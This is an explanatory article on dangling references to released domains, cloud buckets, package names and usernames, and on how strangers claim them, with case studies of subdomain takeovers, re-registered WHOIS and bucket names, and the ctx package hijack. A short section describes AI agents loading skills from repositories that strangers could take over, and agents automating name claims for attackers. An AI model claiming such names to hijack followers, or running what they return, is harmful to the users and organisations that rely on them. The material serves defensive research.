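# Dangling references to unclaimed resources, and what AI agents change

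## What a dangling reference is

A dangling reference is a pointer to a name that nobody holds. The pointer may sit in a document, a program, a configuration file or a record in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates internet names into the numerical addresses of machines. The name may be a web domain, a software package, a storage area in a commercial cloud, or a username on a code-hosting site. While the name is unclaimed, anyone who uses the pointer gets an error. Once a stranger registers the name, the pointer works again and returns whatever the stranger has put there.

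The free name is an unclaimed resource, and whoever registers it claims it. A follower is any person, ordinary program or AI agent that still uses the pointer. AI agents are language models that act through tools, for example by running commands, installing software or opening accounts.

### How names come free while pointers stay

Domain registries, package indexes, cloud providers and code-hosting sites all act as registries, in that each keeps a list of unique names and decides who gets which. Most go by first come, first served, as GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, does for account names. The package index for the Rust programming language kept this rule after a debate about squatters, who take names only to hold them. In Rust Blog's *Update on the October 15, 2018 incident on crates.io* (2018), the index's team reasoned that squatters would satisfy any content requirement with random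 content, and that ruling case by case would lead to errors and constant disputes. Under *Name Retention*, the policy of the Python Package Index (PyPI), a developer who has long published a project elsewhere has no right to its name if someone else uploaded under it first, even if the developer's project is the famous one. Registries with rules like these check whether a name is taken, but they generally don't check who still relies on it.

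Pointers spread, and no registry tracks where they are. In *It's By Design*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Surana and Gamazo Sanchez found pointers to deleted cloud resources in source code, documentation, automated build pipelines, package manifests and container images (programs packed with everything they need to run). Between January and April 2024, they counted more than 8,000 deleted resources referenced in Microsoft's public code, images and packages alone. Other users' copies of that code carried the same pointers. A holder who gives up a name cannot edit those copies and usually has no list of them.

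A name can become available in three ways. First, it can lapse, as domains do. Registrants hold domains for terms of one to ten years, according to *FAQs for Registrants* (2018) from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names. If the registrar deletes an expired domain, the old holder has 30 days to restore it, and after five more days anyone may register it. A delay like this, during which nobody new can claim the name, is a holding period. Second, the holder can delete the resource or give up the name, as usually happens with cloud storage. Third, the name may never have been held. Surana and Gamazo Sanchez found that a generic account name common in tutorials belonged to no one, and language models produce plausible names for packages that don't exist (hallucinated names). Package names and usernames seldom lapse, because keeping them requires no recurring fee. PyPI never removes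 a project just because its owner abandoned it, and GitHub turns down requests to release usernames that look inactive.

How much damage a claim can do depends on what those who follow the reference do with what it returns. Some run it, as a build script does when it downloads and executes an installer. Some trust it, as a customer does when reading payment instructions on a page under a firm's own domain, or as an AI agent does when it loads a skill file (a text file of instructions for a type of task). Others send secrets to whoever claimed the resource, often without knowing. For example, a browser attaches login cookies to its requests. Sites under one domain can share cookies, as Squarcina, Tempesta and colleagues point out in *Can I Take Your Subdomain?* (2020), so a stranger who controls a forgotten subdomain may be able to read or alter cookies that the main site uses.

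### The four classes

| Class | Who hands out the name | How it usually comes free | What followers do with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Domain registries, through registrars | It lapsed | Trust it; send it secrets such as mail and logins; sometimes run it |
| Cloud resources | Cloud and hosting providers | The holder deleted it; sometimes it never existed | Run it, trust it or send it secrets, depending on what it held |
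| Package names | Package indexes | The holder deleted it, or it never existed | Run it |
| Usernames | Code-hosting sites | The holder changed to another name | Run the code under it; trust the instructions |

A domain is a name such as example.com. According to ICANN's *The Domain Name Registration Process* (2023), a registrant obtains the name through one of more than two thousand accredited registrars, and a registry operator maintains the database for each ending, such as .com. The registrant can create subdomains, such as shop.example.com, without anyone's permission, and publishes DNS records that set where each one points. An A record gives a machine's numerical address. A CNAME record makes one name an alias for another, often one at an outside company that runs the registrant's shop or blog.

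These aliases often cause problems. Squarcina and colleagues give two reasons why a DNS record outlives its target: the person who released the resource never told the person who manages the domain, or the resource expired unnoticed. A stranger who claims the target then controls the organisation's subdomain, which is called a subdomain takeover. The organisation still holds its domain. The name left free to claim is usually that of a cloud resource, so most such cases belong in the second row of the table. A hosting provider can block the takeover by requiring proof of control, a check that whoever attaches a domain to an account also controls that domain. Squarcina and colleagues found providers that did not require it.

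A storage bucket is a named container for files in the cloud. On Amazon's storage service, S3, bucket names are by default unique across all customers within a very large group of regions, and the name appears in the web address of every file in the bucket. Amazon's documentation, *Namespaces for general purpose buckets*, warns that after a bucket is deleted, another customer can take its name and may receive requests meant for the old bucket. Amazon also offers bucket names tied to a single account, which no other customer can ever take.

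A package index is a public catalogue of reusable code. A package manager, such as pip for Python, fetches packages from it by name, along with the other packages they need. A single project has dozens or hundreds of these, according to *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022), so a developer may depend on many names without typing them. Before an owner deletes a project from PyPI, Python's package index, the site warns that the name will become available to any other user. A user quotes this warning in the forum thread *Delete an existing project on pypi and then create one*.

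A code-hosting account has a username and holds repositories, the folders that contain a project's code and its history. Each repository's address contains the username. According to GitHub's *Username changes*, when someone changes their username, anyone can claim the old one, and GitHub redirects the old repository addresses to the new ones. A redirect stops working as soon as the old username's new holder creates a repository with the same name as the original. But for heavily used projects, according to GitHub's *Username reference*, GitHub permanently withdraws the old combination of username and repository name. A name that a registry will not hand out again is called a retired name.

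The classes are also connected, because some services grant a name to whoever controls a particular domain. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) examines what happens when such a domain changes owners. The new registrant may be able to take over the linked name. The original owner may also keep publishing packages under that name after losing the domain.

### An invented example

The following case uses example.com, which IANA reserves for documentation and doesn't let anyone register. The bucket's name starts with a prefix that no Amazon customer can use.

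A small software firm at example.com stores its installer in a bucket called amzn-s3-demo-installer. The setup guide at docs.example.com gives a one-line command that downloads the installer from the bucket and runs it. A customer pastes the command into the script that prepares new office laptops, and a blogger copies it into a tutorial. Two years later the firm moves its downloads elsewhere, corrects its guide and deletes the bucket to save on storage, believing that this completes the move.

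The bucket's name is now free. The customer's script fails at that one line with an error saying that the bucket does not exist, but the laptops work well enough that nobody investigates. Some months later, a stranger who has read the tutorial creates a bucket with the same name and uploads a different file under the old file's name. The next time the customer sets up a laptop, the script downloads and runs the stranger's file. The stranger didn't need a password or a software flaw, and the address is exactly the one the firm published. The firm could easily have prevented this by emptying the bucket and keeping it, as AWS's *General purpose bucket naming rules* advise.

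### The comparison with a memory error

Surana and Gamazo Sanchez call the problem a cloud-scale version of "use-after-free", an error in programs written in languages such as C and C++. Such a program requests a block of memory, stores the block's address in a pointer, and returns, or frees, the block when it has finished. If the program later uses the old pointer, it reads memory that may by then hold something else. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *All Use-After-Free Vulnerabilities Are Not Created Equal*, call the old pointer a dangling pointer and say that using it normally corrupts data or crashes the program. An attacker who gets their own data into the freed block can also extract information or take control of the program.

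*Use-After-FreeMail* (2018) had already extended the idea to any setting in which someone can silently exchange one resource for another, and tested it on free email accounts. Of the addresses it tested from leaked databases, 33.5% were no longer valid. In two user studies, with 100 and 31 participants, the attack affected between 11% and 19% of users. The samples are small, but the attack works the same way as the invented example. Other services still have the old address on file, so whoever holds it next receives the mail.

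The comparison with dangling pointers in memory fits names that lapsed or that a holder deleted. Somebody obtains the name, others point to it, the holder releases it, and a stranger reuses it. Nothing in the pointer records who the holder was supposed to be. The comparison does not fit names that never existed, since nobody released them. It also makes reuse look harder than it is, because an attacker on memory has to get the system to hand out the right block, whereas a registry gives a stranger exactly the name requested. Numerical addresses in the cloud are closer to memory in this respect. Squarcina and colleagues describe an attacker who allocates address after address to get the one that a record still points to. Repair is also harder for web addresses, because nobody can find every copy of one, whereas a programmer can in principle search a program for every copy of a pointer.

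### Typosquatting and dependency confusion

Typosquatting is one of two related attacks that also end with a stranger's package on someone else's machine. The attacker registers a lookalike name, such as a popular library's name with two letters swapped. *AgentGuard* (2026) counts typosquatting as one form of package confusion, alongside names that reorder the words of the original or replace one with a synonym. The real name still belongs to its rightful holder, and the victim reaches the stranger's package by mistyping or misreading that name. Whoever follows a dangling reference can copy the name exactly and still reach the stranger's package.

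In dependency confusion, an outsider publishes a package on a public index under the same name as a package that a company keeps on a private index. A package manager that checks both indexes may pick the public package, for example because it has a higher version number. The reference does not dangle, because the company holds the private name, but the public name was free to claim. If the company deletes the private package but still refers to it, the reference becomes a dangling one that the outsider's package can fill.

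Ladisa and colleagues, who sorted 107 ways of attacking open-source software, also file typosquatting separately, under name confusion. They put both dangling references and the abuse of a package manager's choice of source under the distribution of malicious versions of legitimate packages. They use "dangling references" to mean the reused names and web addresses of orphaned projects, so the term excludes names that never existed. Similarly, *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) proposes a defence against dependency confusion that ties names to an authoritative registry, but leaves typosquatting out of scope as a naming problem.

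The distinction matters when choosing a defence, because a filter against lookalike names may stop a stranger from claiming the exact name of a deleted project, but only by chance. In the thread *Are the names for deleted projects retained on pypi?*, a PyPI administrator explains that a deleted project's name generally becomes available, but that the filter had blocked the name in this case because it resembled another project's.

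### The two roles of an AI agent

An AI agent can follow a dangling reference by installing the package or visiting the address, or it can search for dangling references and claim the names they point to.

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) measures the follower's exposure, using 238,180 distinct agent skills collected from three marketplaces and GitHub. Each skill is a skill file with any scripts that belong to it. Two of the marketplaces only list skills, and their command-line tools fetch the files from GitHub. On these two, the researchers found 121 skills that depended on seven repositories a stranger could have taken over. Among the skills with download figures, the median was 25 downloads and the highest was 2,032. The researchers registered the usernames themselves and kept them out of others' reach, so the results show exposure rather than actual takeovers.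 The 121 skills are probably an undercount, because the researchers tested only repositories with five or more stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark).

They set that threshold because they could not automate GitHub account registration and had to create each test account by hand. An agent that can open accounts might do this work for an attacker or an owner. A defensive registration is the claiming of a free name, which is then left harmless, so that nobody else can misuse it, as Holzbauer and colleagues did with the usernames.

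## Checking domain names that have lapsed

Anyone who finds an old domain in a document or program needs to know who holds it now and what traffic it still receives. Public records show whether a domain is registered, about to become available or recently re-registered, but no record shows who still uses it. In the best-known case, the researchers greatly underestimated how much the domain was still used.

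### From expiry to release

For domains under generic endings such as .com, ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy*, last updated in 2024, requires the registrar to remind the holder about a month and about a week before expiry. The registrar must write again within five days after expiry if the registration is neither renewed nor deleted. Holders can easily miss these messages. Infoblox (2026), a network security company, blames many losses on forgotten mail accounts and the departure of employees who handled renewals. ICANN suggests that holders give a second contact address outside the domain, since mail to the domain may stop when the domain stops working.

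On the expiry date, the registry usually extends the registration automatically. If the registrar then deletes the name within a grace period, it gets a refund. Nominet's *Domain Lifecycle* gives this period as 45 days for generic endings. The registrar decides how much of that time the holder has to renew. *Do You Have a Domain Name?* (Gutterman, 2018) explains that a registrar may delete an expired name at once or give the holder between 1 and 45 days to renew it. After that, the registrar can delete the name, auction it or keep it.

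The registrar must interrupt an expired domain's DNS while the holder can still renew. If the registrar deletes the name eight or more days after expiry, the interruption must cover at least the last eight days in which renewal is possible. The website and mail therefore fail while the holder still has time to renew.

The holding period starts when the registrar deletes the domain name. During the first part, called redemption, the registry switches the domain off, blocks transfers and marks the public record. The holder can still have the name restored, but only through the registrar that deleted it. During the second part, called pending deletion, the holder can no longer have it restored.

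| Stage | Length | Can the old holder recover the name? |
|---|---|---|
| Grace period after expiry | Up to 45 days, at the registrar's choice | Yes, by renewing |
| Redemption | 30 days from deletion | Yes, through the registrar that deleted it, possibly for an extra fee |
| Pending deletion | 5 days | No |
| Release | Until someone registers it | Only by registering it before anyone else does |
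| Re-registration | As long as the new holder renews | Usually only by buying it back |

A name can become available for registration 35 days after expiry if the registrar deletes it immediately, or after about 80 days if the registrar waits the full 45 days. Country-code domains are less predictable because their operators set their own rules, and some offer a shorter redemption period or none.

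A holder who counts on having 75 days to notice the mistake may have much less time if the registrar auctions the name. The 30-day redemption period begins only when the registrar deletes a name, and a registrar that sells a name doesn't delete it. OpenSRS, a wholesale service of the registrar Tucows, auctions expired names and lets the old holder reinstate them during the first 40 days after expiry. The usual grace and redemption periods don't apply to names it considers sold.

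Buying back a lapsed domain is expensive. Infoblox once failed to renew a domain that it used only internally. The new owner asked for $40,000, Infoblox declined, and the asking price has since risen above $52,000. Other organisations told Infoblox about demands above $100,000.

### Visitors, reputation and embedded code

The new holder of a lapsed domain receives the old site's visitors, because links and bookmarks still lead to the same address. According to *Used domain names are valuable*, a page from the Dutch national registry, SIDN, the domain may also keep its standing with search engines, and mail platforms may continue to trust it. Honest buyers want these benefits too, since a start-up with an established name doesn't have to build an audience from nothing.

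Infoblox has estimated what an expired domain's history is worth to one criminal buyer, a group it calls Sable Squirrel. The group controls more than 10,000 domains, most of them used for pirated football streams that promote gambling. Some are lookalike names, and others are expired domains that once belonged to newspapers, charities, companies and universities. Infoblox's *7 million in expired domains fuel a streaming empire* prices roughly 160 of the expired names at more than $430,000 in total, or about $2,700 each. The $7 million in the title extrapolates from those 160 names to the rest of the group's inventory, so it holds only if they are typical. Infoblox also confirmed that 405 of the group's domains controlled malware on infected machines, while many still showed football to human visitors. About 12% of its customers' networks had looked up such a domain since late 2025. Security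 filters that trust older domains more are poorly suited to stopping this.

The new holder of a lapsed domain can also receive traffic through other websites. A web page often loads scripts or images from another company's domain, and the visitor's browser requests them each time whether or not that company still exists. Infoblox describes a marketing start-up whose content-delivery domain expired after a larger company bought the firm. Major media sites had embedded addresses under that domain. For years the addresses returned nothing, and apparently nobody removed them. In February 2026 a criminal group claimed the domain and began sending the sites' visitors to malware, even though the media companies had not let any of their own domains lapse.

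### Programs that keep calling

WHOIS is an old lookup service that returns a domain's registration details. Each domain ending has its own WHOIS server, and because the servers' addresses rarely change, programmers tend to write them into their tools. The server for .mobi, an ending meant for mobile sites, moved to a new address some years before the domain of its old address expired in December 2023. watchTowr Labs' *We Spent $20 To Achieve RCE* (2024) describes how the security company's researchers bought that domain, expecting queries from a few outdated tools.

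The researchers switched on a server at the old address on 30 August 2024. Within hours it had received queries from about 76,000 distinct network addresses. By 4 September it had logged 2.5 million queries, and the researchers counted more than 135,000 systems in all. Network addresses are only a rough measure of machines, because one machine can use several addresses and many machines can share one. The sources included government mail servers in several countries and well-known security services.

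Some certificate authorities also relied on the old server, whose domain anyone could have bought for $20. These companies issue the certificates that prove a website's identity to a browser, and they first require proof that the applicant controls the domain. One accepted method was to look up the domain's contact address in WHOIS and send a confirmation link there. When the researchers began an order for a Microsoft domain under .mobi, the authority GlobalSign offered to send the link to watchTowr's own address. The researchers stopped there and obtained no certificate, so the last step of the attack remains untested.

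Dickson (2024), in *Discussion Period Begins*, cited the watchTowr research when proposing that certificate authorities stop relying on WHOIS contacts. The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, adopted a revised version that November. That version, *Ballot SC080v3* (CA/Browser Forum, 2024), has barred authorities from issuing certificates based on email or phone contact with the person named in the registration record since 15 July 2025. *Ballot SC-90* (CA/Browser Forum, 2025) proposed phasing out all remaining email and phone checks. The researchers handed the domain to the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, which passes on the correct .mobi answers to anyone who still queries it. This protects outdated tools for as long as Shadowserver keeps the domain.

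*Backdooring Your Backdoors* (watchTowr Labs, 2025) describes a second purchase, this time of expired domains that web shells still contacted. A web shell is a small program that an attacker plants on a hacked server to control it later. Many web shells also secretly report to the person who wrote them, who can then use servers that others have hacked. The researchers collected web shells, found that some reported to expired domains, and registered more than 40 of those domains. Their server recorded each request and returned only an error.

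More than 4,000 live backdoors contacted the purchased domains. Four were on government systems, including Nigeria's Federal High Court, and some sent the intruder's password. One type of backdoor accounted for over 3,900 of the hacked sites, so nearly all the contact came through a single domain. A list of lapsed names is therefore a poor guide to exposure until someone has measured the traffic to each. Shadowserver took over these domains too.

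Criminals also exploit lapsed domains. Infoblox's *Dropcatch Scavengers* (2026) follows three groups that buy the expired domains of other criminals ("dropcatching" means registering a name as soon as it becomes available). Hacked websites still contain code that contacts those domains, so each buyer gets the victims without hacking anything. Together the three groups own thousands of domains embedded in tens of thousands of hacked sites. A site's owner therefore has to remove the code even if the attacker's domain has expired.

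### Mail and the accounts behind it

Whoever holds a domain can receive mail for every address under it, including addresses that the previous holder created and forgot. Most online services send a password reset link to the address on file, so someone who registers a lapsed domain can get into accounts at services that have no other connection with it.

The clearest case is ctx, a small package on PyPI. Its owner had registered with an email address on a private domain, published the last release in 2014 and did not use two-factor authentication. Python Security's *Account Takeover and Malicious Replacement of ctx Project* (2022) reconstructs the attack from PyPI's logs. Somebody tried to reset the owner's password on 10 May 2022. On 14 May, at 18:40, somebody registered the owner's expired domain. Twelve minutes later the password reset succeeded, and the first malicious version appeared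 26 minutes after that. It copied environment variables, which often hold passwords and access keys, from any machine that used it and sent them to an outside server. PyPI removed the package on 24 May after several people reported it.

PyPI's administrators estimated 27,000 downloads of the malicious versions, but this figure overstates the number of victims. The package normally had about 1,600 downloads a day, or some 16,000 over the ten days, and the administrators attributed most of the excess to mirrors, servers that automatically copy everything new on the index. Only one other project on PyPI listed ctx as a dependency. The administrators also noted that users who had specified an exact version and checked the file's hash (a short fingerprint of its contents) would have been safe.

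In 2021, researchers at Microsoft and North Carolina State University examined 1.63 million packages on npm, the main index for JavaScript. The Hacker News (2022) reports that they found 2,818 maintainers' email addresses on expired domains, through which an attacker could have reached 8,494 packages, or about one in 200. The figure counts exposed packages, not actual hijacks. In the ctx case, the administrators had already suggested watching for expiring mail domains and freezing the accounts, but they worried mainly about the extra work. PyPI now does something similar. According to its *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025), it has withdrawn its verification from over 1,800 addresses with expiring domains since June 2025.

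### Lapsed domains in training data

Some of the large image collections used to train AI models are lists of web addresses with captions. Each team that wants the data downloads the images itself, perhaps years after the list was compiled, and by then some of the domains have lapsed. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues pointed out that anyone who buys those domains can decide what later teams download from them. The list itself doesn't change, so inspecting it would not reveal the problem.

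The compilers can store a hash of each image beside its address, so that a downloader can reject any file that has changed. This protects against a new domain holder who replaces the images, but it also rejects images that a site has only resized or recompressed. It can't help with a list that was published without hashes, unless someone kept a trustworthy copy of the original files.

### How many re-registrations are malicious

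Nobody has published a reliable figure. Infoblox counted about 65,000 re-registrations a day in the first half of 2026. Of these, 50,400 were under generic endings, where they made up nearly 20% of new registrations. The share was 24.5% under .com and close to 30% under .net and .xyz.

The company got these numbers by comparing newly observed domains with its record of every domain it had seen before. It counted a name if the name reappeared with a new creation date. Names sold before deletion normally keep their old date, so they aren't counted, and many country registries publish no creation dates. The true number of domains that change hands after expiry is therefore probably higher.

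Infoblox tried to find out what happened to the roughly 50,000 domains a day. It looked at changes of registrar, registrant details and name servers, and at links to known parking and auction services, but these often weren't enough to tell how a domain was being used or why someone had bought it. Infoblox gives no figure for the share that were malicious. Its accounts of criminal groups prove that the practice exists on a large scale, but they can't be used to estimate a rate, because the researchers went looking for criminals.

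The nearest substitute is Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026). Of nearly 85 million generic domains registered in 2025, 10% were on blocklists for malicious activity by mid-May 2026. Interisle estimates that the real share may be 20% after allowing for later listings and related domains that the lists missed. Both figures cover all new registrations, whether or not the name had been used before, so neither measures the rate for lapsed domains. Interisle found that criminals buy most where names are cheap, which suggests a lower rate among sought-after old names. But a domain with a good reputation may stay off blocklists for longer, which would make the lists undercount malicious use of lapsed domains.

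SIDN judges that re-registration usually has an honest motive. Traders buy names to resell them, businesses buy them for the traffic, and security companies register them defensively. That seems right, so a change of holder is weak evidence of an attack.

### How a check goes wrong

A lapsed domain can still load a page, so the most common shortcut, opening the address to see whether a page appears, is unreliable. Automatic link checkers use the same test and mark such a domain as healthy. A registrar may put its own page on an expired domain while the old holder can still renew. ICANN requires that page to state conspicuously that the domain has expired, but a program that checks only for a successful response will miss the notice. After a sale, the page may show advertisements or an asking price. Some investors set up their domains to resemble ordinary hosting.

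A domain that returns nothing can also be misleading, because it may still be registered. It may be in the last days in which its holder can renew it, a registry may have suspended it during a legal dispute, or its holder may use it only for mail. An address that has failed for years can also suddenly start working again, as happened with the media sites.

The registration record is a better place to look, though it is also easy to misread. ICANN's *EPP Status Codes* explains the labels that show a domain's stage. "redemptionPeriod" means that the old holder can still restore the domain, and "pendingDelete" on its own means that release is days away. "autoRenewPeriod" appears when the registry has automatically extended an expired name, so an expiry date a year in the future may not mean that anyone has paid. For generic domains, these labels are best read in the Registration Data Access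 Protocol (RDAP), the successor to WHOIS. InterNetX notes that ICANN stopped requiring WHOIS service in January 2025.

A renewed domain may also have a new owner. If its creation date is later than the document that cites it, someone has registered the name again since the document was written. An early creation date is weaker evidence that the owner is the same, because a name auctioned before deletion keeps its original date. A domain first registered in 2008 may have changed hands last month. The registrant's details would show whether the owner has changed, but privacy services often hide them. A change of registrar is not conclusive either, since the same holder may have switched to get a better price.

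Scanning the site for malware does not replace these checks. *Dropcatch Scavengers* describes one group that serves its malicious script only when a request matches the exact address embedded in a hacked page. Anyone who probes the domain directly gets a harmless, widely used graphics library. Another group redirects only visitors who arrive from a search engine, and shows suspected scanners the original page.

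Finally, any result goes out of date quickly. Some services try to register names as soon as they become available. Of the Sable Squirrel purchases that Infoblox could trace, 24% were in use on the day of purchase and 94% within two weeks. A domain that had lapsed at one quarterly review could easily have been in use by a new owner for two months by the next.

Most people who check a domain cannot find out what its new holder intends, but they usually don't need to. If a script downloads an installer from the domain, or an account sends its password resets there, it matters little whether the holder is a criminal or a trader waiting for a good offer, because the trader may sell to anyone. If the pointer only leads human readers to a page, the holder's motive matters more, and the only harm may be a dead or altered link.

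## Checking deleted cloud resources

A lapsed domain follows a published timetable, and anyone can look up its stage, but deleted cloud resources have no equivalent. No public register shows who holds a storage bucket or who held it last year, and each provider decides whether and when to release a name. Researchers have repeatedly shown that strangers can claim such names and that many machines still use them. There is less evidence of actual abuse, and most of it comes from one study, which found mainly search-engine spam.

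### Why a stranger can get the same name

A customer who creates a web app or a bucket usually chooses its name, and the provider adds its own domain to form the web address. Nothing in the address identifies the customer. The provider's servers look up the name in each request and return whatever is stored under it. Once the name of a deleted resource is available again, the next customer who chooses it gets the same address.

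*Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to this free choice of names. The old address is visible in the DNS record, so a stranger knows which name to request. Providers usually assign numerical addresses at random from a large pool, so a stranger can't request a particular one, but a later customer will probably receive it. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, also lets customers attach a name of their choice to a numerical address, and Microsoft warns that someone else can reuse that name after the original resource is deleted.

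Deleting a resource leaves the organisation's DNS record in place. References in code and documents are even harder to clear, because many are in files that don't change or are generated automatically. A container image keeps the addresses it was built with, and a script may keep writing an old address into new files after the people who wrote it have moved on. watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later* reports that Emscripten, an open-source compiler project, removed a bucket from its documentation in March 2015, and that the bucket was still receiving requests for the project's installer more than nine years later. This gives only a rough idea of how long references can outlast a resource, because only Amazon knows when the project deleted the bucket.

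### CNAME, MX and NS records

The type of a dangling DNS record determines what a stranger gains from it. With a CNAME record, whoever claims the target controls one subdomain, including its pages and possibly the cookies that the main site shares with it.

An MX record specifies the server that receives a domain's mail. Whoever controls that server can receive password reset emails, just as the buyer of a lapsed domain can. The website still looks the same, so visitors have no reason to suspect anything.

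An NS record names the server that answers DNS questions about a domain. Whoever controls that server can write the answers, which lets them create subdomains, redirect the website and divert the mail. Squarcina and colleagues rank this as the most powerful position for an attacker, who can also reliably obtain certificates for the subdomains.

A dangling NS record is therefore the most serious of these, but CNAME records cause most of the known problems. Microsoft's *Prevent dangling DNS entries and avoid subdomain takeover* calls them especially vulnerable, and Silent Push's *How to Detect Subdomain Takeovers from Dangling DNS* singles them out too. This is mainly because a CNAME record often points to a name that a stranger can choose. Cloud DNS services, by contrast, spread their customers at random across many name servers, so an attacker may need many attempts to get the right one.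 Still, Frieß and colleagues cite research that found 628 domains open to takeover through outdated NS records. Their own study of abuse collected only CNAME and A records, so it cannot be used to estimate how often criminals exploit MX or NS records.

Which cookies a stranger can read also depends on the type of resource the record points to. A bucket can hold only files, so a stranger who claims one can read only the cookies that scripts in the page can access. A web app or virtual machine receives the visitor's whole request, including cookies that the site has hidden from scripts.

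### About 150 abandoned buckets

In November 2024 the researchers who had bought the lapsed WHOIS domain searched for references to deleted buckets on S3, Amazon's storage service. They looked for buckets that seemed to have belonged to governments, large companies, technology and security firms, or major open-source projects. They found about 150, re-created each one in their own account and logged the requests it received.

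Over two months the buckets received more than 8 million requests and cost a little over $400, including the cost of searching the logs. That is about 53,000 requests and $2.70 per bucket. These averages are a poor guide to any single bucket, because the researchers created each bucket as they found it, so some had less time to collect requests, and because the traffic was very uneven. One type of file used in building software received over a million requests, while a script meant for embedding in web pages received about 2,000.

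The requests came from government networks in the United States, Britain, Poland, Australia, South Korea, Turkey, Taiwan and Chile, among others. They also came from military networks, banks, universities, Fortune 100 companies and security firms. The researchers identified the sources using public records of who holds each network address. These records identify the network but not the machine, so a request from a university could have come from a payroll server or a student's laptop.

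The machines requested software updates, ready-to-run programs, virtual machine images, and templates that set up systems in a customer's cloud account. New VPN appliances from one vendor appeared to be requesting their configuration. Staff reach an internal network through these gateways, and whoever supplies the configuration controls the gateway. People could also have reached the buckets, because the US cybersecurity agency CISA still had a 2012 advisory on its website that linked to a software patch in one of them. CISA removed the link when watchTowr reported it.

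Each of the 8 million requests was an attempt to fetch a file, and none was in itself a compromise. For harm to follow, the stranger has to supply a file, the requesting machine has to accept it, and someone or something has to run or trust it. One of the busiest buckets had apparently held an antivirus company's updates for Linux. Some very sensitive organisations were still requesting them, but the Linux update tools check the cryptographic signatures of downloads and would have rejected a stranger's version.

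Many Mac programs were only partly protected by their update system, Sparkle, which fetches an unsigned list of new versions but installs an update only if the original developer signed it. A stranger who controlled the list could not install anything silently, but could show users false release notes telling them to download the new version by hand, a trick attackers have used before. Tens of thousands of network addresses requested the list for one popular programming tool, and almost 3,000 requested it for the app of a social network that had closed in 2021.

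The build servers were at greater risk. Hundreds of them requested files that list the other packages a program needs, and the researchers thought it very unlikely that these servers checked signatures. An attacker who answered the requests could have inserted malicious code into the software being built. Servers that appeared to process cards for a payment company also requested an unsigned program.

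Some requests may not have come from real users. The researchers took the requests for virtual machine images as a sign that people were building machines from those images. But the example they print came from a program labelled "box verifier", which may only have been checking that a listed image still existed.

The researchers couldn't look after the buckets indefinitely, and it would have been reckless to release the names just as they published them. They returned a few to vendors they already dealt with and transferred the rest to Amazon. In TechTarget's *WatchTowr warns abandoned S3 buckets pose supply chain risk*, Amazon says it blocked these names from being created again. It also objects that watchTowr didn't notify it before starting, and maintains that its services worked as expected. watchTowr's chief executive, Benjamin Harris, wanted Amazon to stop the reuse of all old bucket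 names. In March 2026, AWS's *Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets* (2026) announced bucket names that only one account can use. These help only with new buckets, because customers can't rename existing ones.

### Deleted resources in Microsoft's code

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, has the same problem as Amazon's. In early 2024, Surana and Gamazo Sanchez found references to more than 8,000 deleted resources in Microsoft's public code, images and packages. The resources covered most of Azure's major services, and the researchers describe six scenarios in which a stranger could have exploited them.

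One case involves a container image that fetched a Python package partly from a deleted web app. Microsoft had removed the web app's address from a build file in one of its public repositories in January 2019, but the image still contained it five years later. A stranger who claimed the web app might have got their code into the image the next time someone built it. This would have depended on how Microsoft's build process worked. The researchers didn't test it because doing so might have affected real systems.

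Another case began when Microsoft moved the Windows installer for its Azure command-line tool to a new address in April 2024. An automated account submitted each new version to a Windows package catalogue, and on 30 April it submitted the old address, which was unclaimed by then. A second automated account tested the link and stopped the submission because the link did not work. The same test would probably have passed if a stranger had already claimed the address and put a file there. The researchers claimed it themselves and recorded several attempts to download the installer, so the old address was still in use.

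They also created a storage account under the generic name that many tutorials use as a placeholder. In four weeks it received about 54,000 requests from 2,176 network addresses, an average of about 25 each. Almost no real software relied on the account. Most of the requests were guesses at folder names, and many were for files that typically contain passwords. Two addresses sent requests meant to operate web shells, which this type of storage cannot run. Not all of the requests were scans. More than 1,000 requests for Word documents came from Microsoft's own network, and the researchers never found out why.

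Strangers were evidently already scanning cloud storage in bulk, whether or not a particular account looked worth targeting. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023) supports this with an experiment using decoy buckets. Buckets named after companies attracted the most scanning and abuse, and in eight cases somebody used login instructions planted in the files to try to get into a server. These scanners mostly wanted secrets from buckets that somebody still held. Neither study observed these scanners claiming free names, although anyone who probes names in bulk also learns which ones don't exist. More recently, Silent Push's *Welcome to Danglegeddon* describes using AI workflows to look for exposed subdomains in four sectors.

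The placeholder account is also a reason to be careful with watchTowr's total. Almost no software depended on the account, yet it drew as many requests in four weeks as the average abandoned bucket did in two months. Scanners are unlikely to have produced the many bucket requests that named specific old files or came from update tools. But the 8 million probably include a good deal of scanning, and the number of requests alone doesn't show how many followers a name has.

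Microsoft took over the reported resources within four months and replaced or removed many of the references. It also stopped customers from creating resources with the reported names, since other people's code might still contain those names.

### Counts of exposure and of abuse

Academic estimates of how many domains point to released cloud resources range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. Frieß and colleagues review the earlier research. *Detecting and Measuring Security Implications of Entangled Domain Verification in CDN* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) adds a survey of content delivery networks (CDNs), which serve copies of websites from machines around the world.

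| What the researchers counted | Where they looked | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Dangling DNS records, in 2016 | The 10,000 most popular sites, and .edu domains | 467 |
| Domains pointing to free numerical addresses | 130 million domains pointing to commercial clouds | Over 700,000 |
| Sites with exploitable subdomains (Squarcina and colleagues) | The 50,000 most popular sites | 887 |
| Subdomains open to some form of abuse on CDNs (Lin and colleagues) | 89 million subdomains of the top million sites | 332,710 |
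| Dangling subdomains on vulnerable CDNs (Lin and colleagues) | The same 89 million | 1,449 |
| Cases of actual abuse (Frieß and colleagues) | 1.5 million cloud-hosted names, growing to 3.1 million | 20,904 |

Much of the difference comes from how much each study searched and what it counted. The 700,000 domains are about 0.5% of those examined, while the 887 sites are nearly 2%. The study that found the 887 sites counted each one once, however many of its subdomains were exposed. It also found 13,532 potentially vulnerable domains, about 15 times the number of sites.

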